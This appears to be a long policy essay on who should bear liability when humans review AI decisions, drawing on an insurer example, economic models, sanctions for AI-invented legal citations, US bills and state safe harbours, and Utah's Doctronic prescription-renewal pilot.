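Immunity wouldn't make the insurer more careful if patients recovered more than 5.5% of the harm in damages, because it would then review carefully without a reward. Nor would it help if they recovered less than about 3.1%, because nominal review and the occasional lawsuit would cost the insurer less than the $600,000 it would spend on careful review. The exact limits depend on the hypothetical figures, but in general immunity can't be worth more to a company than the liability it removes. It therefore offers the least where patients rarely sue, which is also where ordinary liability is weakest.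 To get careful review there, a legislature would have to make it easier for patients to recover damages or pay for the review in some other way.

If the insurer has to pay for verification, the conditional immunity works only when verification costs less than $3.50 a claim.

### When careful review is worth its cost

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of negligence in 1947 that compares costs in much the same way. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. For the insurer, careful review costs $5.50 a claim more than nominal review and prevents an extra error in 2% of claims. Each error costs $5,000, so careful review prevents an expected loss of $100 a claim. Under this test, the insurer is negligent if it chooses nominal review, because it exposes patients to that loss to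 save $5.50.

If every wronged patient sued and courts applied the formula accurately, the insurer would review carefully. Because it would not be negligent, it would owe nothing for the remaining errors, and its total cost would be $600,000, the same as under immunity for verified careful review. That form of immunity therefore has the same effect as a negligence rule that works as intended. Neither would compensate the 80 patients, but strict liability would.

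Courts rarely have this much information. The insurer's burden is easy to calculate, but a court would also need the AI's error rate and the share of errors its reviewers catch, which the insurer may never have measured. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, points out that a hospital may use AI because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. The doctor then couldn't verify the result with any amount of effort, so the burden has no sensible value. Judges may also infer from an accident that someone must have skipped a precaution. Htin would have courts look for concrete steps instead, such as a system that requires a judge to enter reasons before seeing a defendant's risk score.

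Careful review is worthwhile only if the AI errs often enough. Review costs $6 a claim and prevents 60% of errors, each of which causes $5,000 of harm, so it breaks even at an error rate of 6 ÷ (0.6 × 5,000), or 0.2%. If the AI erred in only 0.1% of claims, careful review would cost $600,000 a year to prevent $300,000 of harm.

The break-even rate of 0.2% depends heavily on the assumptions. Six dollars for ten minutes is $36 an hour, which is less than most American doctors earn. At $180 an hour, the break-even rate would be 1%. If pay stayed at $36 but reviewers also changed one right decision in every thousand to a wrong one, at a cost of $5,000 each, the rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.37%. If instead each error cost a patient $50,000, the rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. An insurer might therefore be right to stop reviewing claims for reading glasses but keep reviewing every refusal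 of care after surgery.

The insurer's own break-even rate is much higher, because it bears only 5% of the harm. Under ordinary liability, it prefers careful review to nominal review only if the AI errs in more than 4.4% of claims. Immunity for verified careful review lowers that threshold to about 2.4%. If the developer then improves the AI so that its error rate falls from 4% to 2%, careful review is still well worth its cost to society, but the insurer goes back to nominal review because it has less liability to escape. Patients are worse off as a result, because 1,800 errors remain, compared with 1,600 when the AI was worse and the review was careful. A legislature could avoid this by requiring careful review until the error rate falls below society's break-even rate.

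Establishing that the error rate is that low takes a lot of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a formula for how many outputs must be audited, and all found correct, to justify giving up review. To be 95% confident that an AI errs in less than 0.2% of claims, the insurer would have to audit about 1,500 claims and find no errors.

Lijo also models a reviewer who decides how long to check each output. If the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate, they check a more accurate AI's work faster but let through just as many errors, until the AI is so accurate that they stop checking. A reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy works faster and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine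 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment was small and involved no human reviewers, but it suggests that a developer who exaggerates an AI's accuracy can reduce the supervision the AI gets.

### When the developer can respond

The insurer example assumes that the AI's error rate is 4% under any liability rule. In reality, the developer can spend money to lower that rate, and liability affects how much it spends. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this decision together with the supervisor's choice of effort.

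In the model, an expert such as a surgeon chooses between a safe option and a risky one that has a higher payoff but may injure someone else. An AI recommends one of the two. If its information is sound, the recommendation is right. Otherwise the AI is hallucinating, and its recommendation is no better than chance. The expert can put effort into checking the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can put effort into making hallucinations rarer, but the expert can't see how much.

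If the expert is liable for the injury, the expert checks exactly when checking is worth the effort. In one illustration by De Chiara and colleagues, the expert would choose the safe option if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. Between 57% and 95%, the expert would check any recommendation to take the risk. Above 95%, the expert would follow the AI without checking. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for injuries and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see.

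If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the expert becomes less careful. In the same illustration, the expert stops checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding the expert liable can be better only if it leads the expert to check and the check is worth the effort. Once the AI is accurate enough, holding the developer liable is always better, because the expert wouldn't check under either rule and a liable developer will at least keep improving the system.

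Supervision can also make the developer less careful. Let *q* be the probability that the risky option is harmful, *H* the size of the harm and *m* the share of hallucinations that a check exposes. A small increase in accuracy saves a liable developer an amount proportional to *qH*/2 if nobody checks, but only (1 − *m*)*qH*/2 if the expert does. In the insurer example, halving the AI's error rate would prevent $10 million of harm without review but only $4 million with careful review. It is efficient for the developer's incentive to fall somewhat, because review leaves less harm to prevent. But De Chiara and colleagues show that better supervision can push the developer's spending below the level that is best for everyone.

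They also consider a rule, similar to a reward for supervision, under which an expert who checks the AI's recommendation escapes liability and the developer pays instead. Experts then check too much, even when the AI is accurate enough to follow blindly, because checking protects them from liability. For low-risk decisions, this protection may be their only reason to check. This waste is more likely when the check is poor at exposing hallucinations, as a nominal review is, because a check that finds nothing lets the expert go ahead without liability.

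The conditional rule can still lead the expert to decide well without removing the developer's reason to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues find that simply holding the expert liable is never the single best of the three rules if courts can verify that the expert checked and what the check found. Under the conditional rule, unlike under the insurer's immunity, the injured person can still recover damages from the developer.

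Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a similar rule in *Liability for robots II*. A robot's operator would be liable for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer would be liable for accidents in which neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. Under this "manufacturer residual liability", the hip patient's insurer would pay for errors if it reviewed claims only nominally. If it reviewed them carefully, the developer would pay for the 1,600 remaining errors. The insurer would have the same reason to review carefully as under conditional immunity, but patients would keep their $400,000.

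The developer would pass some of this cost on to the insurer, ideally as a fee for each claim, so that heavy users paid more. The developer would also want evidence that the insurer was negligent, because proving this would free the developer from liability. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to build record-keeping into their robots for this reason. Such records could help the hip patient, who otherwise has no way of learning that the doctor spent only 50 seconds on her file.

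The model assumes that courts set the standard of care at the right level. If they don't, a developer could avoid paying by issuing unrealistic instructions, much as Tesla long did with its drivers. Guerra and colleagues also limit the rule to robots over which a person has some control.

### Users who overestimate themselves or the AI

The models so far assume that users know their own limits. In 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin argues that such lapses are predictable when people monitor a system that rarely fails.

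*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models users who pay less attention the more the AI does for them. In its numerical example, a user without AI handles every situation, with an effort cost of 40 and expected harm of 10. A basic AI needs the user in only 60% of situations, but the expected harm each time rises to 20. An advanced AI needs the user in 20%, with expected harm of 30. The basic AI costs 5 to develop and the advanced one 25.

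A quarter of users don't realise that their inattention causes harm, so they undervalue an AI that would spare them from intervening. The developer can charge a low price that everyone accepts or a high price that only the other three-quarters will pay. Some of the figures below come from the example, and the rest follow from its assumptions.

| What the developer sells | Profit if users pay for harm | Profit if the developer pays for harm | Cost to society |
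|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI at a low price | 11 | −1 | 41 |
| Advanced AI at a low price | 7 | 1 | 39 |
| Basic AI at a high price | 5.5 | 5.5 | 44.5 |
| Advanced AI at a high price | 2 | 2 | 48 |

If users pay for the harm, the developer earns most by selling everyone the basic AI, and the cost to society is 41. If the developer pays instead, it earns more by selling the basic AI at a high price than by selling the advanced AI at a low one. A quarter of users then go without the AI, and the cost to society rises to 44.5. Making the developer pay for all the harm therefore leaves society worse off in this example. If the developer kept the price low, it would switch to the advanced AI and the cost would fall to 39, which is the usual argument for holding developers liable. Different numbers could also reverse the result.

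Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that developer liability can lead to better AI but can also slow its spread or stop a company from developing it at all. In a second version of their model, every user understands the problem and can make an effort to pay closer attention. Users should then bear all the liability. This gives them a reason to pay attention, and the developer still has a reason to improve the AI because users will pay more for one that causes less harm.

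In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a later paper, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study users who trust the AI too much. These users put too little effort into their own judgement, and the developer can exploit their mistake when deciding how accurate to make the AI. Moving part of the liability to the developer sometimes reduces both problems. If users judge the AI correctly, it is again best to hold them fully liable. A court can't observe mental effort, even if a log shows that a doctor had the file open for ten minutes, so Obidzinski and Oytana rule out a negligence test here.

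In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, Chopard and Musy (2025) find that two rules lead both the developer and the doctor to take the right amount of care. One makes the developer strictly liable and the doctor liable only if at fault. The other makes only the doctor liable.

### Why the models disagree

These models support operator liability, developer liability and several mixtures of the two. Their conclusions differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what buyers and courts can see.

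| Model | Can buyers judge the AI? | Can courts judge the user's care? | Best rule in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Chiara and colleagues | No | Only under some of the rules compared | Expert liability may be best while checking is essential, developer liability once the AI is accurate enough |
| Guerra and colleagues | No | Yes | The negligent operator pays, otherwise the manufacturer |
| Obidzinski and Oytana on inattention | Yes, but some misjudge themselves | Not part of the model | Depends on the market; full user liability if users know their limits and can pay closer attention |
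| Obidzinski and Oytana on automation bias | They overestimate it | No | Sharing can be best; full user liability if users judge the AI correctly |

When De Chiara and colleagues drop the first of these assumptions and let buyers see the AI's accuracy, holding the expert liable produces the best possible result, because the developer can now charge for improvements. A regulator could give buyers this information by publishing independent measurements of each system's error rate. Such measurements are usually an argument for rewarding performance instead of supervision, but here they would also make supervisors' liability work better.

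A large insurer can already test an AI on thousands of its own files, but a small medical practice can't. This is a reason to hold the insurer liable but shift some of the practice's liability to the developer.

*Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a robot that sometimes runs by itself and sometimes needs a human driver, and assumes that courts can observe everyone's care. Strict liability and negligence then work equally well at making the manufacturer and the driver careful. But because the manufacturer is a monopoly, it may still invest too much or too little in research under any of the liability rules, so liability can't replace competition policy.

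None of the models' recommendations fits the hip patient's case exactly. The models generally assume that a liable party pays for the full harm, whereas the insurer pays for 5% of it. They also treat the user as one person who chooses how much to check and bears the consequences. Here, the insurer gives its doctor 50 seconds, the doctor decides how to use them, and under vicarious liability the doctor rarely pays. A rule that makes insurers hire more reviewers therefore won't necessarily make them more attentive.

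### Lawyers who answer for AI-invented citations

Lawyers are closer to the single user in the models, because those who file a document usually decide how carefully to check it and are personally responsible for its contents. In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the invented court decisions, imposed a $5,000 penalty. The case became famous, so American lawyers have since had good reason to know that AI invents citations and that courts punish lawyers who file them.

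Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

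Most of these cases do not involve lawyers. In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers had risen from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Not all of the 587 entries record a punishment. Of these entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment, with a median payment of $3,000. The largest payment was $110,204, although payments can include the other side's legal fees. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Some courts also restrict where a lawyer can practise. A US appeals court suspended two lawyers from appearing before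 it for six months, and the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer, as So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

A $3,000 fine is a weak deterrent by itself. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and checking a brief's citations takes an hour, the fine alone justifies the check only if the chance of having to pay it is at least 10%. Suspension, public embarrassment and lost clients probably matter more. De Chiara and colleagues model such losses as damage to the expert's reputation, which in some cases is enough to make the expert check even when the developer pays for the harm.

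The rise in cases through 2025 doesn't prove that sanctions failed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the share containing false citations could have fallen while the number of cases rose. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts increased their penalties after finding that lighter ones had not deterred the conduct, and that courts apply sanctions unevenly.

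The recent fall in cases doesn't prove that sanctions work either. The database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert wrote. Larger penalties may have contributed, but Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) casts some doubt on that explanation by citing research in which false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. But that research only covers models up to GPT-5.1, which is no longer current, and provides little evidence about legal tools that look up cases. The latest figures may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and each decision concerns a document filed weeks or months earlier.

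People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison. They can use the same AI, but courts usually only warn them, judging by Charlotin's entries for late April 2026. If sanctions deter lawyers, cases involving lawyers should fall faster than cases involving people who represent themselves. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), lawyers accounted for 509 of the 1,345 cases worldwide by April 2026, or 38%. In Vaquill's American count six months later, they accounted for 39%. These figures show no sign of a faster fall among lawyers, but they are running totals covering different countries, so we could easily miss one. Quarterly counts for each group would be a better test, and anyone could compile them from Charlotin's public data.

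The cases show that some careless review persists despite personal liability, even when conditions favour careful checking. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do the same. The hip patient's doctor has a harder judgement to check and no opponent reading the file, so the threat of liability would probably do less to prevent careless review.

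Courts can also consider how much time a reviewer had. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* described a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented citations. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two but spared the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for it. If courts treated insurers the same way, the doctor with 50 seconds might escape a penalty, and the managers who set that pace would be held responsible.

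## Choosing who receives liability protection and on what conditions

No law enacted so far in the United States or the EU gives anyone immunity from damages simply because a person supervised an AI system, so a patient injured by a medical AI system can still sue even if a doctor reviewed her file. Legislatures have relaxed regulatory duties for supervised systems, and a few have given companies a defence if they follow a risk-management standard or tell people that they are dealing with AI.

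A legislature that wanted to change this would have to decide whom to protect, from which claims, on what condition, how strongly and for how long. Two recent American bills were nearly opposite in whom they would protect.

### Protecting the developer: the RISE Act

The RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give a developer immunity from civil liability for errors its product generates when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card covers the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations, and the specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer must also tell professionals clearly how the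 product is known to fail. It may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety and it gives written reasons.

The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, nor uses outside professional work. Where it applies, it overrides state law.

None of the conditions concerns what the professional does. Suppose a doctor at the hip patient's nursing facility uses AI to plan when she should go home. The developer would be equally safe whether the doctor spent 50 seconds on the prediction or ten minutes. The bill relies on the doctor's own liability to produce the care. (The insurer's doctor is a less certain case, because the patient may not count as that doctor's client.)

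A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that one fault in a widely used product can expose its developer to claims from thousands of clients it has never met, while the professional knows things about the client that the developer doesn't. Disclosure also addresses a problem that De Chiara and colleagues found in their model, where a developer that doesn't pay for injuries has no reason to improve accuracy that buyers can't see. If model cards let buyers compare products, developers could charge more for better ones. But developers write their model cards from their own tests, so a small practice would still not know how a product performs on its patients.

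The more serious objection concerns faults that no doctor could have noticed. Suppose the software underestimates recovery times for women over 75 who live alone, because the developer carelessly left most of them out of its training data. The developer doesn't know about the fault, so the documents don't mention it. The doctor checks the prediction as carefully as any competent doctor would and accepts it, and the patient falls. She can't recover damages from the developer, which was careless but not reckless, or from the doctor, who wasn't careless. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the developer would owe her full damages if she could establish the defect.

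The bill was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. It went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Protecting the reviewer: California's AB 2575

The California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026), by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, aimed to protect health workers who use AI. It would not have given them immunity from damages, but its June 2026 text protected them in two narrower ways.

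The first was to stop anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical AI system from arguing that a nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The state's AB 316 already prevents defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, so AB 2575 would have restricted the next most obvious defence.

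The bill would have stopped companies from passing the whole loss to the reviewer, but they could still have passed on part of it by presenting evidence of other people's fault. Suppose a nurse accepts a bad recommendation and the patient loses $100,000. If the nurse's decision counts as a superseding cause, the developer pays nothing. Under the bill, the developer could still have persuaded a jury that the nurse was 40% responsible.

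The second protection barred employers from retaliating against a worker based "solely" on the worker's override of the AI or reliance on it. Including reliance was an odd choice because it would have shielded a nurse who accepted every recommendation unread from punishment for doing so, although the bill kept the nurse's duty to meet the ordinary standard of care. The protection covered only workers who provide direct patient care, so it left out the insurer's doctor who has 50 seconds for each file.

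The bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature. An early version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would also have prohibited AI tools from replacing professional judgement in health care. The June version required hospitals to give workers information about their AI systems on request. By late August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, the bill changed only the Civil Code and the Labor Code, which suggests that this requirement had also been removed.

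Supporters of Assembly Bill 2575 wanted to stop companies from using health workers as scapegoats. National Nurses United (2026), a nurses' union, said the bill would make it harder for developers and deployers to evade accountability. Opponents included groups representing physicians, hospitals, health plans and the life sciences industry. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* gives their main objection, which is that a hospital could not take corrective action if a clinician wrongly overrode an accurate safety alert and a patient was harmed.

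The bill's text doesn't quite support that objection. A hospital could still discipline a clinician for substandard care, because the ban covered only action based solely on the override. But the clinician would argue that the override was the alleged substandard care, and the hospital might prefer to avoid the lawsuit. The worry also has some support from the kidney trial, where doctors did most of their damage by rejecting correct suggestions. A bill that protected overrides made in good faith, while letting hospitals retrain people whose overrides were usually wrong, would have answered much of the objection.

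Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The nurses' union said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI.

### Protecting the deployer

Neither bill would have protected the deployer, although deployers set the staffing and pace of review. Offering protection to the insurer is the most direct way for a legislature to encourage more careful review, but it is also the most dangerous, because the insurer saves money both by rushing its doctors and by refusing to pay for care. The protection would have to depend on what the reviewers achieve, or at least on how much time they get.

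The person who reviews the AI's output, such as a doctor, has the strongest moral claim to protection but the least power to improve anything. Shielding the doctor from personal blame does patients little harm as long as the employer stays liable. It could also make records more honest, since a doctor who doesn't fear a lawsuit can write down that there was no time to open the physiotherapist's notes.

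### Which claims the protection covers

An injured person can claim damages, a regulator can impose a fine, and a licensing board can discipline a professional. A law can protect someone from one of these but not the others. Reports that a government has "eased liability" often omit which kind it eased.

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 President Trump's AI task force asked federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to get them to report critical cyber incidents. Officials thought that the existing standards for taking action against companies might discourage reporting. The account comes from one unnamed administration official, because the meeting was not public, so the exact terms are uncertain. In October, the same task force had warned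 developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face consequences, and Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* described an administration embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

As reported, the request concerns what regulators do to companies, not what injured people can recover from them. It rewards reporting and doesn't require human supervision. But the idea could also apply to supervision, since reviewers often know about an AI's errors before anyone else does. A regulator could promise not to fine an insurer for errors that its doctors found and reported promptly, while leaving patients free to sue over them. This would give the insurer a reason to want its doctors to find errors, whereas at present finding them only creates evidence against it.

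### Which conditions to attach

Protection can depend on who uses the system, what the company discloses, what procedures it follows or what results it gets. The RISE Act combines the first two. The laws passed so far mostly reward procedures and disclosure.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the most ambitious such law, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It created a rebuttable presumption that a company had taken this care if it carried out a list of duties. For a deployer, these included a risk-management programme, regular impact assessments, notices to the people affected and a chance to appeal against a bad decision, with human review where technically feasible. If the state's attorney general had accused an employer of using software that rejected older applicants, the employer could have shown that it had carried out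 every duty on the list. The court would then have presumed reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that managers had ignored complaints from older applicants.

Human review was therefore one item on a long list, and it came after the decision. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so the presumption would not have applied if a rejected applicant sued under other laws. Nobody tested the presumption, because legislators postponed the Act and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Texas has a similar protection. Since January 2026, a company there has had a defence if it finds its own violation, for example through testing, and substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework. There too, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

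Utah's safe harbour is narrower. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a 2025 law, SB 226, that requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in certain consumer transactions. The law's safe harbour protects a business only from enforcement of these disclosure rules, provided its AI makes clear at the start of a conversation and throughout that it is not human. This condition is easy to meet and to check. The law also confirms that businesses remain liable if their AI breaks consumer protection law.

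Another Utah law from 2025, on mental health chatbots, comes closer to rewarding supervision. It gives suppliers a defence, mainly against accusations of practising therapy without a licence, if they maintain and follow a detailed written policy. The policy must have licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot. The therapists supervise the product without approving each message. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but a court may find it hard to judge how much they contributed.

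| Law or proposal | Who benefits | Condition | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Developer | Publish documents about the product and its known failures | Immunity from damages when a professional uses the product | In a Senate committee |
| AB 2575 | Health worker | Provide direct patient care | No retaliation for overriding or relying on AI; companies can't treat the worker's inaction as a superseding cause | Vetoed |
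| Colorado's 2024 Act | Developer and deployer | Carry out the listed duties | Presumption of reasonable care against the attorney general | Repealed before taking effect |
| Utah's SB 226 | Business using generative AI | AI identifies itself throughout | No enforcement of the disclosure rules | In force |
| White House request | AI companies | Report critical incidents | Limits on action by regulators | Advice to agencies |

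### How strong to make it

Immunity gives a company the most certainty and the patient the least. It lets a judge dismiss the case early, which saves the company legal fees as well as damages. A presumption or an affirmative defence lets the court give more weight to the facts of a particular review, so companies value it less.

A cap on damages lies between these. The patient can still win, but only up to a limit. Caps do the most harm to people with the largest losses, and the common kind, which limits compensation for pain and suffering, is particularly hard on people like the hip patient. She is 78 and has no wages to lose, so much of her loss from the second fracture is pain and no longer being able to live alone. Reducing every award by half, instead of cutting off awards above a fixed sum, would at least treat patients alike.

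Medicine has tested several of these options. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in a few specialties use compliance with official treatment guidelines as a defence against malpractice claims. Patients could not use the same guidelines to show negligence. Doctors appear to have invoked the defence only once. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 past malpractice claims in Oregon and found that a similar rule would have helped the doctor in about 1% of them. Often no guideline fitted the case closely enough, or the dispute was about something else.

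Doctors evidently respond much more when the law changes what counts as ordinary good practice than when it offers an optional defence they may never need. Some American states used to judge doctors by local custom and later switched to a national standard. Frakes (2013) found that the gap between those states' treatment rates and the national rates then shrank by 30–50%, although patients' health did not measurably change.

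Evidence on whether weaker liability makes care worse is mixed. American soldiers cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate that immunity reduces spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. But Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after five states capped malpractice damages. The military study is the better test of full immunity, but its result applies poorly to the hip patient's insurer, because military doctors don't pay damages personally even when patients can sue, and their employer doesn't profit from refusing care.

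Cybersecurity law offers the closest parallel to a reward for good procedure. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defence to claims of negligent security if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. The requirements vary with the company's size and resources. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, while Connecticut protects companies only from punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Other states have since passed laws of this kind.

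Good estimates of how these laws affected the number of data breaches are hard to find, partly because companies settle most breach lawsuits and courts therefore rarely rule on the defence. Ohio's law also excludes claims for breach of contract. The laws may have led some companies to adopt a standard earlier, or lowered the price of settlements, but neither effect shows up in court decisions.

A safe harbour for supervision that required close compliance with a detailed protocol would probably repeat the Maine and Oregon experience, and few cases would qualify. If it required only a general programme of human oversight, as the cybersecurity laws require a general programme of security, more companies would use it, but compliance would show less about the 50 seconds spent on a particular file. Security programmes also have an advantage over human review, because software can run many of their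 controls the same way every day, while reviewers get tired.

### When protection should end

AI systems change quickly, so protection needs an end date or an event that ends it. The RISE Act gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the missing update causes. Requiring causation is fair to the developer, because it keeps its immunity when a late update has no effect.

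The bill requires the developer to disclose a fault but not to repair it. Suppose the developer learns on 1 March that its software underestimates recovery times for older women. It has until 31 March to tell doctors, and it may be immune from liability for injuries in the meantime. If it updates the documents on time but doesn't fix the software, it keeps its immunity unless a court decides that leaving a known fault in place was reckless. A stricter rule would suspend immunity for injuries to the affected patients until the developer fixed the fault or stopped the software from making predictions about them.

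An end date also forces a legislature to check whether human review still helps after the AI has improved.

### Earning protection by performance: Utah's prescription pilot

The rival approach rewards measured results and lets human review shrink as the evidence improves. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the AI to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The AI checks the patient's identity and current prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and applies clinical guidelines. If a case looks complicated, it passes it to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and the list of about 190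 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances.

The agreement plans to reduce human review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Review every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

In standard supervision terms, the first phase has a human in the loop and the later phases move to a human on the loop. The state has since made it harder to move to phase 2. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals separately, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move.

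Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August 2026 that the pilot was still in phase 1 and doctors had not yet reduced their role. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor disagreed, a second one looked at the case. Counting a recommendation as correct if either doctor accepted it raised the figure to 97%. Doctors called 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious.

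For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommendations to renew. The first doctor questioned about 65 of them, and the second doctor accepted about 43 of those, leaving about 22 that neither would approve. This procedure could only raise the number approved, because no second doctor reviewed the 655 or so that the first had accepted. A fairer test would also send a random sample of those to a second doctor.

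Whether a system passes could depend on which agreement figure is used. Utah has approved newer pilots that let AI diagnose and treat a few simple conditions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, review becomes lighter only after the AI reaches at least 95% agreement with doctors and misses none of the warning signs that should stop it. Doctronic would fail a 95% agreement test at 91% and pass it at 97%. Doctronic's own agreement lists rates of agreement with doctors among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark.

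Agreement with doctors is also weak evidence of accuracy. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also judged decisions the AI had already made, so automation bias could have raised their agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This supports the claim that the AI is roughly as good as a typical reviewer, at least on these cases. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

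The reviews required by the agreement can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no dangerous ones, the state can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% are dangerous. After 1,250 clean reviews, that limit falls to about 0.24%. Doctors are much less likely to catch a new problem in phase 3. If one renewal in 500 became dangerous after an update, a monthly sample of 100 would include at least one only 18% of the time. Much of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from phase 2, but company executives told Fierce Healthcare that doctors would sample 10% of cases in that phase, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of the 1,000 in the agreement.

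Early safety results were reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated the worst as "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

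In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had told it about the agreement only after making it, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state kept the pilot running and set up a working group with the board.

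### Who carries the risk in Utah

Doctronic's reward is permission to operate. State and federal law don't ordinarily allow AI to renew prescriptions, although Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. Utah's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for renewals covered by their agreement. Patients keep every right to sue. The RISE Act would do the reverse, leaving regulators' powers unchanged but removing the patient's claim against the developer.

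The agreement's use of a named prescriber is harder to defend. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, who from phase 2 onwards may never have seen the prescription. The office's public answers present the name as proof that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Yet the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against that doctor for relying on the AI, as long as the doctor is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient who is harmed can still sue the doctor, who could then end up in the moral crumple zone. Putting the company's name on the prescription would be more honest.

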